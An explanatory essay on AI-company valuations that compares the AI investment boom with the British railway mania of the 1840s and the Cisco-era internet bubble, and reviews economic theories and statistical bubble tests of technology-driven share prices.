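Waiting to invest can be expensive. Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, more than 28 times as much. The gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares in between. If its value rose by the same multiple again, it would be worth about $50 trillion.

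Public investors owned part of these companies indirectly. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its reorganisation in October 2025, Amazon and Alphabet own stakes in Anthropic, and Alphabet controls Waymo. But these stakes make up only a small part of the value of the very large companies that own them. If a company worth $4 trillion owns $200 billion of a developer's shares and those shares double in value, the company's value rises by only 5 per cent.

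Index funds may have to wait even longer. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, joined the Nasdaq-100 index in July, but SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI were all outside the S&P 500 in September. When a company joins an index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares at the current price, so they get a share of its later profits after missing its earlier growth.

### Could the leaders stay ahead?

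The argument for lasting dominance is strongest if AI speeds up AI research. The best score on Epoch's capability index rises by about 14 points a year, so a three-month lead is about 3.5 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same lead would be seven points. A leader that used its better models to do more research could also lengthen its lead beyond three months, especially if it had more chips and more customer data than its rivals.

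Leading laboratories could also benefit from keeping their best models private. Raschka's estimate covers only publicly available models, so open-weight developers may be further behind the models these laboratories use internally than it suggests. But the laboratories can't earn money from customers with models they don't sell.

Recent share returns suggest that investors expected closed models to bring listed companies more profit than open-weight models. Borri and colleagues compared the weekly returns of the shares most and least exposed to AI. The gap was 0.52 percentage points when they measured exposure by the use of closed models, and 0.23 points when they measured it by the use of open-weight models. This difference does not show that the profit will last.

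The case for expecting competition is that knowledge spreads easily. Researchers change jobs, and followers can train their own models on the leading model's answers. Followers also avoid many failed experiments, because the leader has already shown what works. If AI research runs into diminishing returns, even a follower that improves slowly will catch up. A leader could slow followers down by buying up scarce chips, but governments might object, and high chip prices give others a reason to build more chips.

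Model developers currently seem to face close competition, because several have models of similar quality and open-weight models are not far behind. Chip designers and cloud companies seem better protected while computing power is scarce, but they are spending on new factories and data centres to end that scarcity. An investor who owns all of these companies avoids betting on the wrong kind, but will still lose money if competition passes more of the gain to customers than share prices reflect.

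## How investors fared in earlier technology booms

Investors in British railways in 1845 correctly expected trains to change how the country travelled, and investors in internet companies in 1999 correctly expected the web to bring similarly large changes. Even so, most of those who bought near the peak lost money, and many never recovered it.

### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's railway boom of the mid-1830s, like the larger one in the 1840s, ended in falling share prices, but within a few years the new lines were paying well and the sceptics seemed to have been wrong. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) traces the mistakes of the 1840s boom to that experience. Parliament authorised 805 miles of railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national government's budget was about £50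 million. That spending was 6.7 per cent of GDP, according to an estimate in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015). This is nearly three times the share of US GDP that the five largest technology spenders were forecast to invest in 2026.

The new lines cost more than their promoters had forecast and earned less. The table uses the typical figures given in *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) and assumes that profit was 63 per cent of revenue, as in the plans for the East Anglian Railway.

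| Per mile of new line | Promised | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | £20,000 | £30,000 to £40,000 |
| Yearly revenue | £2,000 | £1,000 to £1,500 |
| Yearly profit | £1,260 | £630 to £945 |
| Return on cost | 6.3% | 1.6% to 3.2% |

The two errors did about equal damage. Odlyzko argues that false accounts only hid the poor returns for a while. Fraud made the headlines because George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders.

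Campbell and Turner report that railway passenger numbers rose by 180 per cent during the 1840s, but passenger receipts rose by only 109 per cent, partly because competition pushed fares down. Receipts per passenger therefore fell by about a quarter. The network grew by 205 per cent, so passenger receipts per mile fell by almost a third.

An index of railway shares fell by 64 per cent between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Dividends, however, rose from 4.7 per cent of invested capital in 1843 to 7.0 per cent in 1847, before dropping to 2.7 per cent by the end of 1850. Share prices had been falling for about two years when dividends peaked, so an investor reassured by current dividends would have held on through much of the fall.

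The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. The shares first sold for £50, rose to £120 and had fallen to £20 by late 1849. In 1850 the lines the company had owned before the railway boom returned 10.1 per cent on shareholders' money, while the lines it added during the boom lost 0.3 per cent.

Campbell and Turner doubt that the managers were incompetent. The share of the established companies' routes with no competing line fell from 72 per cent in 1843 to 32 per cent in 1850. A company that had refused to build would have faced even more competition, and in 1850 the companies with larger networks earned higher returns, though profit figures exist for only 17 companies. Each company may have acted sensibly while their combined expansion ruined their shareholders. Shareholders in today's cloud companies face the same danger if those companies are building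 data centres mainly for fear of one another.

Historians disagree about whether the railway investors were irrational. Odlyzko calls the boom a collective hallucination, since reliable figures already showed that there wouldn't be enough traffic. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that investors predicted short-term changes in dividends well but not longer-term ones, and that railway shares were priced consistently with other shares once short-term growth is taken into account. In both accounts, investors failed to anticipate the effect that thousands of miles of new track would have several years later. Good forecasts of next year's AI profits would similarly give investors little protection, because most of a share's value comes from profits much further in the future.

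### Cisco and the internet boom

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, peaked at 5,049 on 10 March 2000. By October 2002 it had fallen 78 per cent, and it didn't close above its old peak until April 2015. A few companies' shares eventually made money even for people who bought at the peak. Amazon's shares lost about 94 per cent after their 1999 peak, but by the end of 2020 they were worth about 30 times as much as at that peak.

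Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, is a harder case because it was already large and profitable. In March 2000 it was briefly the most valuable company in the world, with a market value more than 200 times its profit for that financial year. Its shares closed at $80.06 on 27 March and didn't close higher until 10 December 2025.

| | March 2000 | October 2002 | March 2010 | December 2025 |
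|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | $80.06 | $8.60 | about $26 | $80.25 |
| Sales in the financial year | $18.9 billion | $18.9 billion | $40.0 billion | $56.7 billion |
| Sales per share | $2.65 | $2.59 | $7.08 | $14.30 |
| Price ÷ sales per share | 30 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

Cisco's sales in the year to July 2002 were the same as two years earlier, so almost all of the 89 per cent fall in its share price came from a lower price-to-sales multiple. Over the full 25 years, sales per share rose more than fivefold, helped by share buybacks, but the multiple fell by 81 per cent, which cancelled out the gain. Consumer prices nearly doubled over that time, so $80 bought only about half as much at the end.

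But a multiple falls largely because investors expect less growth. To separate disappointing growth from a disappointing multiple, an analyst has to start from what a buyer in March 2000 needed. Suppose the buyer wanted 10 per cent a year for ten years and expected to sell at six times sales, the multiple used earlier for Anthropic. Cisco paid no dividends before 2011, so the whole return had to come from the share price:

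1. The share had to reach 80 × 1.1¹⁰, or about $208, by March 2010.
2. At six times sales, that required sales of about $34.60 per share, which means growth of 29 per cent a year.
3. Sales per share actually grew by 10 per cent a year, to $7.08. At six times sales, the share would have been worth $42.
4. Investors in 2010 paid only 3.7 times sales, so the share was worth $26.

Slower growth alone would have cut the price from $208 to $42, and the lower multiple alone would have cut it to $127. On a logarithmic scale, slower growth accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall. A buyer who had counted on selling at ten times sales would have needed growth of only 23 per cent a year, and the lower multiple would then account for about half of the shortfall. In both cases Cisco did well as a business, but its shareholders had paid a price that assumed it would do much better.

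Cisco's record sales were also less secure than they looked. Many of its customers were young telecoms and internet companies spending investors' money. When that funding ran out, Cisco's sales fell by 30 per cent from one quarter to the next in early 2001.

### When the gains go to companies that aren't listed yet

Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999), in *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, propose that a major invention first lowers share prices. Investors realise that new companies will take business from existing ones, so the existing companies' shares fall immediately. The new companies are still private, so their value doesn't appear in the stock market until they list.

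Suppose the listed companies pay $7 a year for ever and investors require 7 per cent, so the market is worth $100. Investors then learn that after ten years newcomers will take half of these payouts. The market drops at once to about $75 and drifts down to $50 as the date approaches. If newcomers worth $75 then list, the market is worth $125. The total value of the market has crashed and then boomed, but the original shareholders have only $50 in shares, plus their dividends.

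The theory was designed to explain the 1970s. Jovanovic (2000), in *Technology and the Stock Market*, reports that the US stock market was worth 113 per cent of GDP in 1968, 45 per cent in 1974 and 132 per cent in 1996. Companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise between 1981 and 1996. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, but Microsoft didn't list until 1986.

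*The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) challenges the usual explanation for the crash of 1973–74, the jump in oil prices. It reports that shares in oil-intensive industries fell no further than others, and that the worst losses came in industries that relied heavily on information technology. This evidence supports the claim that newcomers took most of the gains. The claim that share prices fell in anticipation of information technology is harder to believe, because investors in 1973 would have had to foresee a change that reached most companies a decade later. Inflation was also rising fast, which could have lowered share prices on its own.

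Jovanovic published his article in June 2000, three months after the Nasdaq peaked. He noted that companies that listed in the 1920s were worth nearly $1.5 trillion by 1998, despite the Depression, and predicted that the internet companies that survived would more than make up for those that failed. Amazon's later rise fits what he predicted, but an investor who acted on the prediction by buying the whole Nasdaq still waited about 14 years to break even.

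AI only partly fits the theory. Software shares fell in 2026 because investors feared new competition, and Anthropic added to the stock market's value only when it listed. But Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet were already listed when the boom began, which may be why AI didn't lower the whole market at first.

### When success makes a technology riskier

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) explains how prices can soar and crash even if every buyer is rational. At first, only a few small companies use a new technology. If it fails, their owners lose money but the wider economy is barely affected, so investors can spread the risk and don't ask for a higher return. As the technology proves itself and the rest of the economy prepares to adopt it, everyone's income comes to depend on how well it works. Investors can no longer spread that risk, so they ask for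 a higher return, which pushes stock prices down.

With next year's payout fixed at $1, the growth formula gives an example:

| Stage | Discount rate | Expected growth | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials | 7% | 3% | $25 |
| The technology works | 7% | 4% | $33 |
| The whole economy adopts it | 9% | 4.5% | $22 |

All the news about the technology is good, but the last piece of good news lowers the price by a third. Investors couldn't have known to sell before the fall, because they didn't yet know that the technology would succeed. The pattern looks predictable only to historians, because they study the technologies that succeeded.

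Pástor and Veronesi tested the theory on the internet and on early American railroads. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq's market beta doubled and its volatility tripled, as they predicted, and US productivity growth picked up after 2002. Railroad shares also became more sensitive to the rest of the market in the 1850s, before falling in 1857. This evidence is fairly weak, since volatility rises in most crashes, whatever causes them. *The Greatest Bubble in History* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) tested the same explanation on British railways and found little support for it.

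Gutierrez and Ready (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*. They solved the model again and found that, with its standard settings, prices crash only if the economy must decide whether to adopt the technology on one date fixed in advance. Just before that date, a little good news can lead to immediate adoption instead of none at all, so the discount rate jumps. If companies can adopt at any time, the same news only brings adoption slightly closer. The discount rate then rises gradually, higher expected profits outweigh that rise, and share prices keep climbing. Pástor and Veronesi had reported that the timing made little difference, but for the flexible case they showed the price-to-book ratio, which can fall while the price rises.

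The theory also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. In the dot-com crash, profitability and prices fell together. Gutierrez and Ready found that AI companies' profitability and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, a period when many firms were already adopting AI. Late 2026 fits the theory slightly better, since US share prices slipped from early October after a year of very strong earnings growth. But prices would also have slipped if investors had begun to doubt that the earnings would last.

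### Testing AI shares for explosive prices

Some economists look for bubbles in the pattern of prices alone. The most common test fits this equation to a share's daily prices:

today's price = constant + δ × yesterday's price + noise

If δ is 1, the price is as likely to rise quickly from $200 as from $100. Statisticians call this a unit root. If δ is above 1, the expected daily gain grows as the price rises, and the price is called "explosive". A recursive test estimates δ from the first stretch of data, then adds one day and estimates it again, and so on to the end of the data. An explosive episode starts when the result crosses an upper threshold and ends when it falls back below another.

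Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, adapted the test to allow for changes in a share's volatility over time, because a volatile period can look like a bubble. The standard version found explosive prices in 11 of 12 large technology companies between 2022 and 2026, and in 10 of 11 between 2018 and 2020, so it hardly distinguishes one share from another. The adapted version flagged only Tesla in the earlier period and six companies in the later one: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir.

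The explosive episodes at Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in September or October 2025 and were still running when the data ended in 2026. Nvidia's episode had ended by September 2024. The Nasdaq index showed no explosive episode between 2020 and 2026.

Six is more companies than chance would normally produce, since the threshold allows about one false positive in ten. But when Sarkar and Wells calculated the range of plausible values for δ over the whole period, only Micron's lay entirely above 1.

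Even a clear result wouldn't show that a share is overpriced. With 1,000 days of prices, or about four years, the upper threshold corresponds to a δ of about 1.0007, which is growth of about 19 per cent a year. A company whose value really is growing faster than that can cross it. Prices can also accelerate because investors are correctly revising their forecasts. At a 7 per cent discount rate, raising expected growth from 3 per cent to 4, then 5, then 6 lifts a share's price by 33 per cent, then 50, then 100.

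The test is also a poor guide to when to sell. Applied to the 1990s, it dates the start of the Nasdaq's explosive episode to April 1995, when the index stood at about 830. Even at its lowest point in 2002, the index was about a third higher. Nvidia's shares reached $147 in November 2024, after the test had indicated that the recent episode was over.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* acknowledges that such tests can't prove investors irrational. It sees the greatest danger in private AI developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, most of which have no daily share price to test. It also cites research by Robin Greenwood and colleagues, who found that a crash is more likely after an industry's shares rise sharply, but that average returns aren't necessarily lower. An explosive price is therefore stronger evidence that an investment is risky than that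 it will lose money.

### How the AI boom compares with 2000

Judged by their profits, the largest AI companies look safer than their predecessors. Many of the internet companies listed in 2000 had never made a profit, and profitability across the new sector was falling well before share prices reached their low. In 2026 profits at the largest AI companies were still growing quickly. But Cisco was very profitable at its peak, and railway dividends rose for two years after railway shares began to fall. Profits that depend on a building boom can disappear when the boom ends, and chip makers are now in roughly the position Cisco was in then.

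Relative to current earnings, the market is much cheaper than in March 2000, but individual companies can be as expensive as any were then. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about 26 times its annualised revenue, not far below Cisco's 30. Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster, by almost as much in one quarter as Cisco's grew in a year. To give buyers the same return, Anthropic needed growth of 47 per cent a year for five years, while Cisco needed 29 per cent a year for ten years.

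The financing of AI has also been safer. Many of the telecoms companies that laid too much cable in the late 1990s relied on debt and had little profit to repay it, whereas Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large businesses that don't depend on AI. But the financing is becoming less safe each quarter as these four companies spend all their spare cash and borrow more.

The assets of the AI boom are worse than those of earlier booms because they don't last as long. Trains still run on lines from the 1840s, and the optical fibre laid in the 1990s was still usable when internet traffic grew enough to need it. By contrast, most of the money spent on a data centre goes on short-lived servers. A glut of chips would clear sooner than a glut of railways, which would help the surviving companies, but if demand comes five years later than expected, much of the equipment will have to be replaced.
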